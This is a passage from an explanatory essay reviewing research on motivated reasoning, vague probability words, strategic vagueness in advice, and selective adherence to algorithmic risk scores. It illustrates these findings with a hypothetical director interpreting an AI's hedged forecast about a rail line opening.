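Participants' prior views affected their readings. On average, someone who began at +8 rated the unclear climate summary about 1.3 points higher than someone who began at −8. For the unclear death penalty summary, the difference was about 0.8 points. The text mattered far more. Participants rated the summaries supporting human-caused warming 5.40 on average and those against it −3.52. The effect of prior views was not clearly larger for unclear summaries than for clear ones, although the scale makes such comparisons difficult. A reading that leans towards one's prior view is also consistent with Bayes' rule, as Fryer and colleagues acknowledge.

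Their theory therefore depends more on how beliefs changed afterwards. The summaries were close to neutral on average, so someone who averaged them all with their own view should have ended up closer to the middle, or at least no further away. Instead, 22.9 per cent of participants moved further from the middle on climate change and 31.3 per cent on the death penalty. The paper's headline figure is that more than half of participants polarised, but this includes anyone who moved further from the average final belief on at least one topic. On each topic taken separately, about a third did. The overall spread of beliefs grew for climate change but not clearly for the death penalty.

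Some of those people may have answered a little differently the second time regardless of what they read. The experiment had no group that gave its views twice without reading anything, so it cannot show how many.

Participants exaggerated the summaries that agreed with them, but their prior views had little effect on how they rated the ones that disagreed. Neither model predicts this pattern. If the pattern is real, a reader like the director would recognise a clear warning but make too much of mild encouragement. Fryer and colleagues caution that they may have had too few participants to be sure.

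They also accept that no experiment of this kind can rule out Bayesian reasoning. Readers who know different things can reasonably shift their views in opposite directions after reading the same advice. Suppose the AI reports that the testing team has asked for two more weeks. The director knows that the schedule has three weeks to spare and is relieved that the team expects to finish. The head of operations remembers that the last two requests like this came shortly before failed inspections. Each has good reason to become more confident in their original view. A researcher would have to know what each of them knew to call that a mistake.

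### Separating a belief from a wish

People can read advice in favour of their own view without wanting that view to be true, as readers do in the models of Rabin and Schrag and of Fryer and colleagues. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, found a preference for agreement even where wishes could hardly have played a part. Participants earned money by guessing whether a hidden state was "green" or "orange". They knew the odds in advance, and before guessing they chose one of two computerised sources, each biased towards a different colour. The odds changed too often for anyone to become attached to a colour, and participants knew exactly how each source behaved.

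The best choice of AI depends on the kind of bias. Suppose one AI approves all feasible dates but also half of the unfeasible ones, while another rejects all unfeasible dates but also half of the feasible ones. The director, who thinks March is 70 per cent likely to be feasible, should consult the first, which would be wrong 15 per cent of the time, rather than the second, which would be wrong 35 per cent of the time. If the AIs never say anything false but sometimes withhold what they know, the director should consult the one more likely to report bad news, because its silence suggests that March is feasible.

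Many participants chose the source biased towards the more likely colour in both situations. These participants were as common as those who chose correctly in both, and twice as common as those who always chose the source biased the other way. Many thought their rule was a good strategy, and some defended it with careful but mistaken arguments about probability. Those who chose the better source improved their guesses about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one. The experiment tested which source people consult rather than how they read an unclear message, but it shows that people can favour agreement through faulty reasoning alone.

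A researcher could isolate the effect of a wish by assigning it at random. She could recruit people who know nothing about the rail line, promise half of them a bonus if it opens in March and the other half a bonus if it opens later, then show everyone the same AI answer. On average the two groups would start with the same beliefs, so a consistent difference in their readings would have to come from the bonus. She could also promise some people the bonus only after they had read the answer, to test whether the wish affects the reading itself or only how people describe it later. Economists have studied beliefs by varying people's incentives since at least the 1990s, when Babcock and Loewenstein published work of this kind.

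*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) studies wishes that people already have. Participants answered factual questions, such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

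The design works because participants had already said that "greater" and "less" were equally likely to be true. Neither message could tell them anything about its source. Thaler writes the general case in logarithms, so that the parts of Bayes' rule add up instead of multiplying:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × pull of the wish

Here, φ measures how susceptible a person is to motivated reasoning, and it is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. The middle term drops out because the logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 1 is zero. If people still trust one message more than the other, the likely reason is that they want it to be true. Favouring their prior belief cannot explain the difference, because that belief was evenly balanced around the guess.

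Participants rated messages that suited their political party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, their ratings fell between these two levels. After reading the uninformative messages, participants were also more likely to move their guesses away from the average guess than towards it. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

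This is good evidence that wishes affect whom people trust, although Thaler inferred those wishes from party preference instead of assigning them. The effect was moderate, which may explain why studies using informative messages have disagreed about whether people respond more to good news than to bad. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones, and higher cognitive ability sometimes made it stronger. However, the message in Thaler's experiment, "greater than your previous guess", was clear, and participants had to judge whether it was true, whereas the director has to work out what the AI meant.

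### When opposed groups move together

Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that opposing political groups usually move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, after reading the same text. If wishes and prior beliefs strongly distorted how people take in information, the groups should often move apart. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul calling for a 14.5 per cent flat tax, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, Republicans favoured a flat tax more than Democrats did, by over a point on a seven-point scale in a sample of about 1,000 people recruited online, and by about 2.5 points in a sample of policy professionals. In both samples, the article moved Democrats and Republicans towards the flat tax by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point.

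This result is typical. Coppock (2016) had already found across 20 survey experiments that people's views moved slightly in the direction of the information, whatever they believed at the start. A single article or advertisement usually shifts opinion by about 5 percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. Coppock accepts that some groups move somewhat more than others, but claims more firmly that persuasive information rarely backfires. None of the experiments in the book found that it did. People can be persuaded a little by an argument even when they dislike both it and the person making it.

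That is strong evidence that people do not routinely become more entrenched when they read something unwelcome, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book, the political scientist Jamie Druckman points out that Coppock neither measured nor varied people's motives. Andrew Little adds that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of information without reversing it, and may be why opposing groups do not converge. Thaler's results fit that view, since both parties could easily move in the same direction despite a 9-point difference in trust.

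Druckman also notes that parallel updating requires a common understanding of the evidence. Readers of Paul's article had one, because it clearly argued for the flat tax. In the experiment by Fryer and colleagues, participants on average also recognised which side the clear summaries supported. Coppock's findings therefore give good reason to expect that the director and the head of operations would both become more doubtful if an AI told them plainly that March was too early.

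They are much less informative about "possible, though there are real concerns", because the director and the head of operations may disagree about which way that advice points. If the director moved towards March and the head of operations moved equally far away from it, a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change. For example, if the director went from 70 to 84 per cent and the head of operations went from 30 to 16 per cent, the average would stay at 50 per cent.

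## Do vague words of probability let people hear what they want?

The director and the head of operations can disagree about what "possible" means without either of them misusing English. Researchers have studied such disagreements since at least the 1960s, usually by asking people to translate words into percentages. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) explains that groups agree fairly well on average, but individuals differ widely, and more than most people realise. In one study, readers took "not certain" to mean anything from 5 to 70 per cent. Only words for the middle and the ends of the scale, such as "about as likely as not" and "impossible", have a clear meaning.

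Even a single reader rarely takes a word such as "likely" to mean one exact probability. Psychologists use a membership function to describe what a word means to a particular person. The function gives each probability a score between 0 and 1 for how well the word fits it. For "likely", one reader's function might give 70 per cent a score of 1, 60 per cent a score of 0.5 and 45 per cent a score of 0. The peak is the reader's typical meaning, and the width is the range of other probabilities the word can cover.

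The vagueness of words like "likely" lets people interpret them selectively, but it doesn't show that they do. People's interpretations could differ at random, without favouring anyone's view.

### Publishing a table of meanings

Several organisations have tried to fix the meanings by publishing a table of words and number ranges. Their tables don't agree with each other.

| Organisation | "Likely" | "Very unlikely" |
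|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% | 5–20% |
| NATO | 60–90% | below 10%* |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 66–100% | 0–10% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 5–10% |

*NATO's term is "highly unlikely".

An event with a 57 per cent chance is "likely" in a US intelligence report, an "even chance" at NATO and "about as likely as not" at the IPCC.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested whether the US table helps readers. They had 924 people, about half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the words alone, with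 a link to the table, with a probability range that appeared when the mouse hovered over the words, or followed by the range in brackets.

The main measure was how far a reader's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = (lower of the two upper limits − higher of the two lower limits) / (higher upper limit − lower lower limit)

For example, a reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, when the official range is 5 to 20 per cent. The two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent.

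| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words and a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words and a range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words and a range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The linked table did little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked it. Those who clicked did so for about two of the eight sentences, and their average overlap was still only 44 per cent. Readers also disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

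David Budescu and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments with sentences from IPCC reports. In one that Wintle and colleagues describe, 21 per cent of best estimates fell inside the official range with words only, 19 per cent with the table and 30 per cent with brackets. The IPCC's table may have caused some of the misreading. It defines "likely" as anything above 66 per cent, which includes the ranges for "very likely" and "virtually certain", but a reader could easily assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

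Budescu and colleagues also found that people's readings of the IPCC's words were related to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. This is closer to selective reading than a finding that readings merely vary from person to person. Distrust of climate scientists does not fully explain it, since a reader can think the IPCC meant 95 per cent and still think it was wrong. But the finding is a correlation, and people with different beliefs may differ in other ways that affect how they read.

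Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates in their own experiment. But they asked only how liberal or conservative people were, and a conservative in Melbourne may have no particular view about Afghanistan. The two results are compatible if beliefs affect how people read a probability word mainly when those beliefs are about the sentence's topic.

### Redefining a phrase after choosing it

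Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, proposed how vague words could help people reach the conclusion they want. The experiment compared probability assessments in words and in numbers in an accounting setting, where people often have reasons to prefer one answer.

Suppose a manager would rather not report a possible loss and calls it "somewhat possible" to reassure people. If the loss then occurs, the manager can say that "somewhat possible" always allowed for a serious risk. According to Piercey, people who do this redefine the phrase in two ways. They shift its meaning, which moves the peak of its membership function, and they let it mean more things, which widens the curve. The original meaning is still one of the things the phrase could mean, but it gets less emphasis, so the person doesn't have to disown what they said.

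Even before the loss, the manager can justify an optimistic phrase more easily, knowing that it can be redefined later. Someone who writes "10 per cent" cannot later claim to have meant 40. Piercey therefore predicted that assessments in words would be more biased than those in numbers, yet people would find them more justifiable. The experiment supported both predictions, which also fit Kunda's argument that people need a justification for believing what they want.

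Piercey's participants stretched their own assessments, whereas the director would be stretching the AI's, which the experiment did not test. This could be easier, because the director has no memory of what the AI meant by "possible" to explain away. It could also be harder, because the head of operations can read the same answer and object, or ask the AI for a number.

### Words that point towards an action

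Two phrases can express the same probability and still suggest opposite decisions. An engineer who thinks the signals have a 15 per cent chance of failing might tell the director that there is "a small chance" of failure or that failure is "unlikely". The director would naturally prepare for a failure after hearing the first phrase and carry on after hearing the second. Linguists and psychologists call this property directionality. Positive phrases such as "a chance" and "possible" draw attention to the event happening, while negative ones such as "unlikely" and "doubtful" draw attention to it not happening.

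The choice of phrase can have a large effect on decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which nearly three times as many participants endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied directionality as a form of hidden recommendation. In their first experiment, 258 people imagined consulting a financial advisor about a company's shares. The advisor said that the price was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants then read that they had followed the forecast, buying if the probability was high and not buying if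 it was low, and learned what the price did. They rated the forecast's accuracy, the advisor's share of the credit or blame, and their trust in the advisor. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a credibility score.

Whether the advisor used a word or a number made no difference for high probabilities, but it did for low ones. An advisor who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had said 20 per cent if the shares rose, but ended up with more credibility if they did not. Participants seem to have treated "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and judged the advisor by whether that advice proved right. When the advisor said 20 per cent, it was less clear what the advisor thought they should do.

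The second experiment repeated the result with 601 people and tested this explanation. Before learning the outcome, participants rated how clearly the forecast conveyed the probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. Although the advisor never recommended anything, participants found "unlikely" clearer as a recommendation than as a probability. The reverse was true for "about a 25% chance".

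Participants who saw words also translated them into numbers. On average they put "unlikely" at 48 per cent, with a standard deviation of 27 points. A rise in the shares hurt the advisor who said "unlikely" more than the one who said 25 per cent. If participants had judged the advisor by their own numbers, the opposite should have happened, because a 48 per cent forecast is less wrong when the shares rise. The direction of the word evidently mattered even to people who had only a vague idea of the odds it implied.

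These participants had no initial leaning, so they were responding to a cue in the wording, not reading selectively. In the March answer, "possible" draws attention to opening on time, while "real concerns" draws attention to failing to do so. These opposing cues help explain how the board could hear two opposite recommendations.

### Why an interested advisor prefers words

People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but getting them in numbers. Speakers often have innocent reasons for using words, which are quicker, avoid suggesting a precision that nobody has, and are more tactful. Teigen gives the example of a doctor who says a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement, but those who take it literally are misled. The "may" in the March answer could be tactful in the same way.

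Speakers can also have less innocent reasons for using vague words. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) paired 500 senders with 500 receivers online. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and the receiver had to guess it from the sender's message. The sender wrote one message with a percentage and another with a word from a list of 13, such as "probable", then chose which to send. The researchers sent the chosen message three-quarters of the time and the other message the rest of the time, so that both counted. Senders were paid for accurate guesses by the receiver in some rounds, for high guesses in others, and for low guesses in the rest.

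When senders were rewarded for an accurate guess, they chose words 14 per cent of the time. When they were rewarded for a high or low guess, they were 25 percentage points more likely to choose words. In a second, more realistic study, academic researchers described the results of research papers to government policymakers. The researchers chose words 13 per cent of the time when they were rewarded for accuracy, and were 29 percentage points more likely to do so when they gained from persuading the policymaker.

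Thaler and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of lying. If the true chance is 57 per cent, "66 per cent" is false, but a sender can defend "probable" as true. Most senders stayed close to the truth when they used numbers, even when they stood to gain by exaggerating. In the first study, about three-quarters of their percentages were within 3 points of the true figure or slanted against their own interest. Senders who preferred words slanted their messages more in words than in numbers. Ranges offered a similar excuse. When another group of senders chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range, an incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Senders therefore seem to be drawn to vagueness itself, rather than to some other quality of ordinary language.

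Slanted advice moved receivers' guesses 15 percentage points in the direction the sender was paid to push them, and words were especially persuasive. Even when receivers were told about the sender's incentives, 79 per cent of the effect remained.

An AI doesn't earn a bonus that depends on the director's decision, but the director becomes a sender when passing the AI's answer to the board. The AI called a March opening "possible", and the director can make the chance sound encouraging just by repeating that word. If the AI had put the chance at 40 per cent, the director would have to omit or misquote the figure to do the same.

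### Do numbers solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to use numbers. *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (2021) compared words, numbers and both in an experiment with 1,202 people from the United States and Canada. Participants first saw NATO's table, in some cases without its number ranges. They then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger, which gave the probability that half of them would survive or that half would die. The probability appeared as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a range such as "60% - 90%", or a word with its range. Participants could look at the table again before estimating what the analyst meant.

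The estimates of people who saw only words agreed least with NATO's ranges on all three of the study's measures. Their typical estimate was close to 50 per cent for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just seen a table of terms. Looking at the table again helped them, but they still did worse than people who had the numbers in front of them.

This is partly because some people apparently do not convert such words into numbers. Eleven per cent of the participants who saw words gave about 50 per cent as their best estimate and left no margin on either side, compared with 0.3 per cent in each of the other groups. These participants were no worse with numbers than the rest. Such readers may take "unlikely" mainly as a recommendation, much as participants did in Collins and Mandel's experiments.

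Adding a word to the range gave no advantage over the range alone, and it can make people's estimates less accurate. The same paper describes a 2016 study by Knapp, Gardner and Woolf, in which information about a cancer treatment said either that side effects affected "up to 1 in 10" people or that they were "common" and affected up to 1 in 10. Participants overestimated the risk in both cases, but far more when the information included the word "common".

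Organisations often resist giving numerical probabilities because they fear looking more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its verbal probabilities between 2004 and 2011, writing, for example, "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first but got used to it, and the unit's head reported that people paid more attention to the judgements being made.

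Besides helping readers agree on what a forecast means, the remedy has to work for readers who want a particular reading, and nobody in these experiments had much reason to want one. A range still leaves such readers some choice. The director can read "30 to 60 per cent" as probably near 60, while the head of operations reads it as probably near 30. *Seeing what you want to see* (2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected where they thought the true value probably lay within an ambiguous range. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability did not account for the effect, but explaining the correct interpretation reduced it.

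### Grim news, in words and in numbers

Doctors in intensive care have good reason to suspect that people can hear what they want even in a single number with no range. When a patient is too ill to decide on treatment, a relative or other representative usually decides instead, and these representatives are often more hopeful than the doctors.

In a 2012 study, Lucas Zier and colleagues asked 80 relatives of patients at three San Francisco hospitals to interpret 16 statements that a doctor might make. Some were vague, such as "I am concerned that he will not survive", some were absolute, such as "He will definitely not survive", and three gave a number. The relatives marked what each statement meant on a scale from no chance of survival to certain survival. The researchers told them that the statements were about hypothetical patients, not their own family members.

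In one study, relatives read good news accurately and bad news too hopefully. Their median reading of "a 90% chance of surviving" was 90 per cent, and half of the answers fell between 90 and 95. Their median reading of "a 5% chance of surviving" was 15 per cent, and half of the answers fell between 5 and 40. Alex Smith, a doctor who discusses the study in GeriPal's *He will definitely not survive*, adds that some relatives put the chance of survival at 95 per cent or more even when the statement was grim.

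The scale itself could explain part of this. Someone who marks "5%" carelessly has 95 points of room above it and only 5 below, so even random errors would raise the average. People also tend to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. But the relatives had little trouble with 90 per cent, which is nearly as extreme. And according to The Hospitalist's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*, only 12 of the 80 read all three numbers correctly, but none read any of them too pessimistically, even "a 50% chance", where there was as much room to err downwards as upwards.

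The researchers interviewed 15 people whose answers showed the pattern. Seven had not noticed it, were surprised to see it and could not explain it. The other eight gave several reasons:

- They chose to express optimism while any hope remained.
- They believed that their relative was exceptionally strong or determined to live.
- They ignored the numbers and went by "the overall feeling that the doctor is conveying".
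- They doubted that any doctor can predict survival accurately.

Zier and colleagues point out that the last reason does not explain the pattern, because general doubt about doctors should produce errors in both directions. The second reason is odd because the statements were not about the relative. Some people seem to have answered as if they were, despite the instructions.

Only the third reason is clearly about how to read the statement. A daughter who understands "5 per cent" but marks 30 because her father is a fighter is disagreeing with the doctor, not misreading the statement, perhaps because of what she knows about her father or because she cannot bear the figure. The study asked what the statements meant, but the interviews suggest that some answers reflected what people believed or hoped.

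A later study separated misreading from disagreement by asking relatives of real patients for their own estimate of survival and their guess at the doctor's. Pitt Chronicle's *Differing Expectations for Critically Ill* reports that doctors' and relatives' estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart in 53 per cent of cases. The relatives were usually more hopeful, and the doctors were far more accurate. The relatives' guesses at the doctor's estimate generally fell between their own estimate and the doctor's actual one. They thought the doctor was more hopeful than he or she was, but they also knew the doctor was less hopeful than they were. The gap therefore came partly from misreading and partly from deliberate disagreement, and clearer wording could remove only the misreading.

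This may be why numbers did not reliably convey a poor prognosis when they were tested directly against words. *A Randomized Trial of Two Methods to Disclose Prognosis* (Lee Char, Evans and colleagues, 2010) compared numerical and verbal statements among 169 people who were making decisions for patients in intensive care, and the verbal statements were not reliable either. The less people trusted doctors, the more their own estimate differed from what they thought the doctor's estimate was.

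A direct answer can help people judge how optimistic a doctor is. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, an online randomised trial, relatives of people with chronic lung disease saw a doctor respond to the question "What do you think is most likely to happen?" They thought the doctor was more optimistic when the doctor answered indirectly or turned the conversation to the patient's goals than when the doctor answered directly, but they were just as confident that they had understood. Whichever answer they saw, about three-quarters were more hopeful than they believed the doctor to be.

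Doctors disagree about whether they should try to correct relatives who are too optimistic about a patient's prognosis. Zier and colleagues argue that false hope can lead relatives to choose treatment the patient would not have wanted, partly to protect themselves. Smith replies in GeriPal that attacking a family's optimism at such a moment may harm them and damage their relationship with the doctors. Smith also suspects that many relatives hope for survival while knowing at some level that the patient is dying, and a single mark on a scale cannot record both.

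## Do people follow clear AI advice more when it suits them?

The director and the head of operations can argue about what "possible" means, but they have little room to interpret a score of 4 out of 10. If people still act on such a score more readily when it matches their own view, ambiguity can't be the reason. Experiments with clear advice therefore provide a baseline for judging how much selectivity vague wording adds.

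Research on officials gives some reason to expect that people follow even clear AI advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) draws on several studies of public decision makers, including one on politicians by Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019). These studies found that decision makers tend to give more weight to information that fits their beliefs and to dispute information that doesn't, even when it is as plain as a performance indicator.

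Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a similar result with AI advice. Mental health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then saw a mock AI recommendation. They rated it as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. But people can accept a matching recommendation without changing their minds, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself show bias. In a better test, people have to give something up to follow the advice.

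### Three experiments on teachers' contracts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed such a test. Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to end the contract of one of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

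The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. One had a positive written evaluation, one a mixed evaluation and one a negative evaluation. The teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, so anyone who acted on the score had to dismiss a teacher whom the personnel officer had rated above a colleague. The task resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a record of good teaching.

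In February 2020, 605 Dutch citizens made this choice about three teachers with typical Dutch names. They were plausible decision makers because laypeople can sit on Dutch school boards. Only 11.5 per cent of those shown the algorithm's scores followed them and dismissed the teacher who scored 4, compared with 11.9 per cent of those shown the consultants' scores. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the negative written evaluation instead. The participants showed no sign of trusting an algorithm more than human experts.

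The next experiment, in March 2020, tested selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the teacher with the 4 now had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This group often faces negative stereotypes, so people who adhere selectively should act on the low score more often when it is hers. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent in the analysis, 12.3 per cent of those who saw the Moroccan-Dutch name acted on the score, compared with 8.6 per cent of those who saw a Dutch name. The odds were 1.5 times as high for the Moroccan-Dutch name (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40).

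In February 2021, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, 1,203 of whom were of Dutch descent. The result was reversed, with the civil servants acting on the low score for 5.0 per cent of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3 per cent of Dutch ones (odds ratio 0.57, p = .020).

| Share who acted on the low score | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name |
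|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, human experts' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| **All citizens** | **8.6%** | **12.3%** |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, human experts' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| **All civil servants** | **8.3%** | **5.0%** |

### How much the Dutch results can support

The evidence for selective adherence among the citizens is weak. Few people followed the score, so the result depends on the difference between about 47 decisions out of 383 and 35 out of 409. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still turn up in about 8 of every 100 such experiments (p = .083). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also report a one-sided figure of .042, which is legitimate because they had registered their prediction in advance. But a one-sided test ignores a gap in the opposite direction,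 and the civil servants later showed one. When the researchers kept only the citizens who had read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5 against 7 per cent and was not significant on either test.

The evidence is weaker still for AI advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse, because people might feel permitted to act on a prejudice when an apparently objective score supported it. Among the citizens, the gap was 1 percentage point with the algorithm's score and nearly 7 with the human experts'. The difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance (p = .147), so it does not show that algorithms protect against the bias, but it also does not suggest that they make it worse.

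The study also never tested whether participants would dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher when her score was high, because she always had the lowest score. Someone who ignored the score and wanted to dismiss her because of her name would therefore look the same in the data as someone who trusted the score more because it was hers. The analysis assumed that a negative stereotype was more common among people of Dutch descent, instead of using each participant's own view of Moroccan-Dutch people.

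Experiments of this kind often fail to detect discrimination because participants want to appear fair, so the true effect among the citizens could be larger than the measured effect.

The same wish could explain the civil servants' answers, particularly since they belonged to a survey panel with links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think a scandal is the more likely explanation. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for further checks, with nationality as one of its criteria. It had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the survey began on 2 February. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

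The civil servants were also less willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert (4.8 per cent against 8.6 per cent). The gap was smaller and not significant among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. This result supports the idea that the scandal made people wary of algorithms, but it does not test whether the scandal also changed how they treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

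Combining the two groups gives about 7.8 per cent for Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.4 per cent for Dutch ones, which is no sign of selective adherence overall. This is a crude comparison, because the groups differed in age, occupation and much else.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

Many US courts use a risk assessment, a statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use these estimates. Their participants gave probabilities instead of making a single choice, so the study could detect smaller differences than the Dutch experiments.

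In June 2018, 554 people whom they had recruited online each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated their risk in steps of 10 percentage points. All of the defendants had gone free before trial, so the researchers knew what each had done and could pay participants for accuracy. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw the tool's prediction. Green and Chen then calculated the score's influence for each defendant:

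influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

This measure is the weight of advice, except that it uses another group's average instead of the person's own first estimate. Overall influence was 0.61, so these participants relied on the score more than on their own judgement. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = .02).

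The difference is smaller in terms of risk. Higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. Participants went above the score for 30 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white ones, and below it for 29 per cent of Black defendants and 37 per cent of white ones.

These results fit a stereotype of Black defendants as more dangerous, but they could also arise partly because participants mistakenly counted a defendant's record twice, once through the score and again on their own. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were young or had more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had longer records on average. Once Green and Chen took such characteristics into account, race no longer predicted whether participants went above or below the score. Race still helped predict how much influence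 a higher score had, so double counting may not explain everything.

A larger experiment in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) found a much bigger difference. Of the 1,156 people who assessed defendants, some simply saw the score beside the profile. When the score was higher than other people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. That gap of 0.38 compares with 0.14 in the earlier experiment, which used a similar task, so the true size of the gap is uncertain. Higher scores in the earlier experiment were only about 11 points above the unaided estimates on average, and dividing by such a small number turns small shifts into large changes in influence.

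The gap was only 0.07 among people who wrote down an estimate before seeing the score. Part of that improvement may come from a difference in measurement, because the researchers could compare each of these people's final estimates with their first. But the researchers measured how far people departed from the score in the same way for everyone, and the racial difference in that measure also fell, from 2.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

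Feedback did not reduce the gap, which was again 0.38 in a group that learned after each estimate whether the defendant had missed court or been rearrested. This group's estimates were also less accurate than those of people who saw the score without feedback, apparently because many began to guess 0 or 100 per cent. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, by contrast, feedback led people to choose the more accurate advisor. Their participants could compare two advisors on questions with definite answers, whereas a single defendant's return to court is weak evidence of whether 30 per cent was a good estimate.

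People can also agree about what a score means and still make unequal decisions. In Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans. Seeing a risk score changed both how they estimated risk and how much weight they gave it. In the detention task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loans task, they became more cautious, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. A director shown a numerical risk of signal failure might likewise worry more about safety and less about passengers waiting for the line, without favouring either reading of the number.

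### When an AI contradicts a diagnosis

The diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues comes closer to an everyday conversation because participants heard the recommendation spoken aloud. It mainly tested whether a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, would change how people respond to agreement and disagreement. Participants found that voice warmer and more trustworthy than a flat, machine-like one, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions.

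The participants chose among three diagnoses for each case. They changed their choice in nearly half of the cases where the AI contradicted them, but in only 4 of the 324 where it agreed.

This doesn't mean that people followed the AI mainly when it suited them, because someone with complete automation bias would change their decision every time the AI disagreed and never when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain the changes, but they see confirmation bias in the other results. Confidence rose much more after agreement than it fell after contradiction, and participants took about 1.8 times as long to decide after the AI contradicted them.

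However, an unbiased person could respond in much the same way. Suppose a participant thinks their diagnosis has a 60 per cent chance of being right and gives each of the other two 20 per cent. Suppose they also believe that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and that its errors fall equally on the two wrong answers. If the AI agrees with them, Bayes' rule raises their confidence from 60 to 92 per cent. If it names one of the other diagnoses, the probability of that diagnosis rises to 67 per cent and the probability of their own falls to 25 per cent. They should therefore switch, and be slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they were in the old one. Disagreement would also explain the longer decision time, because it gives them something to reconsider.

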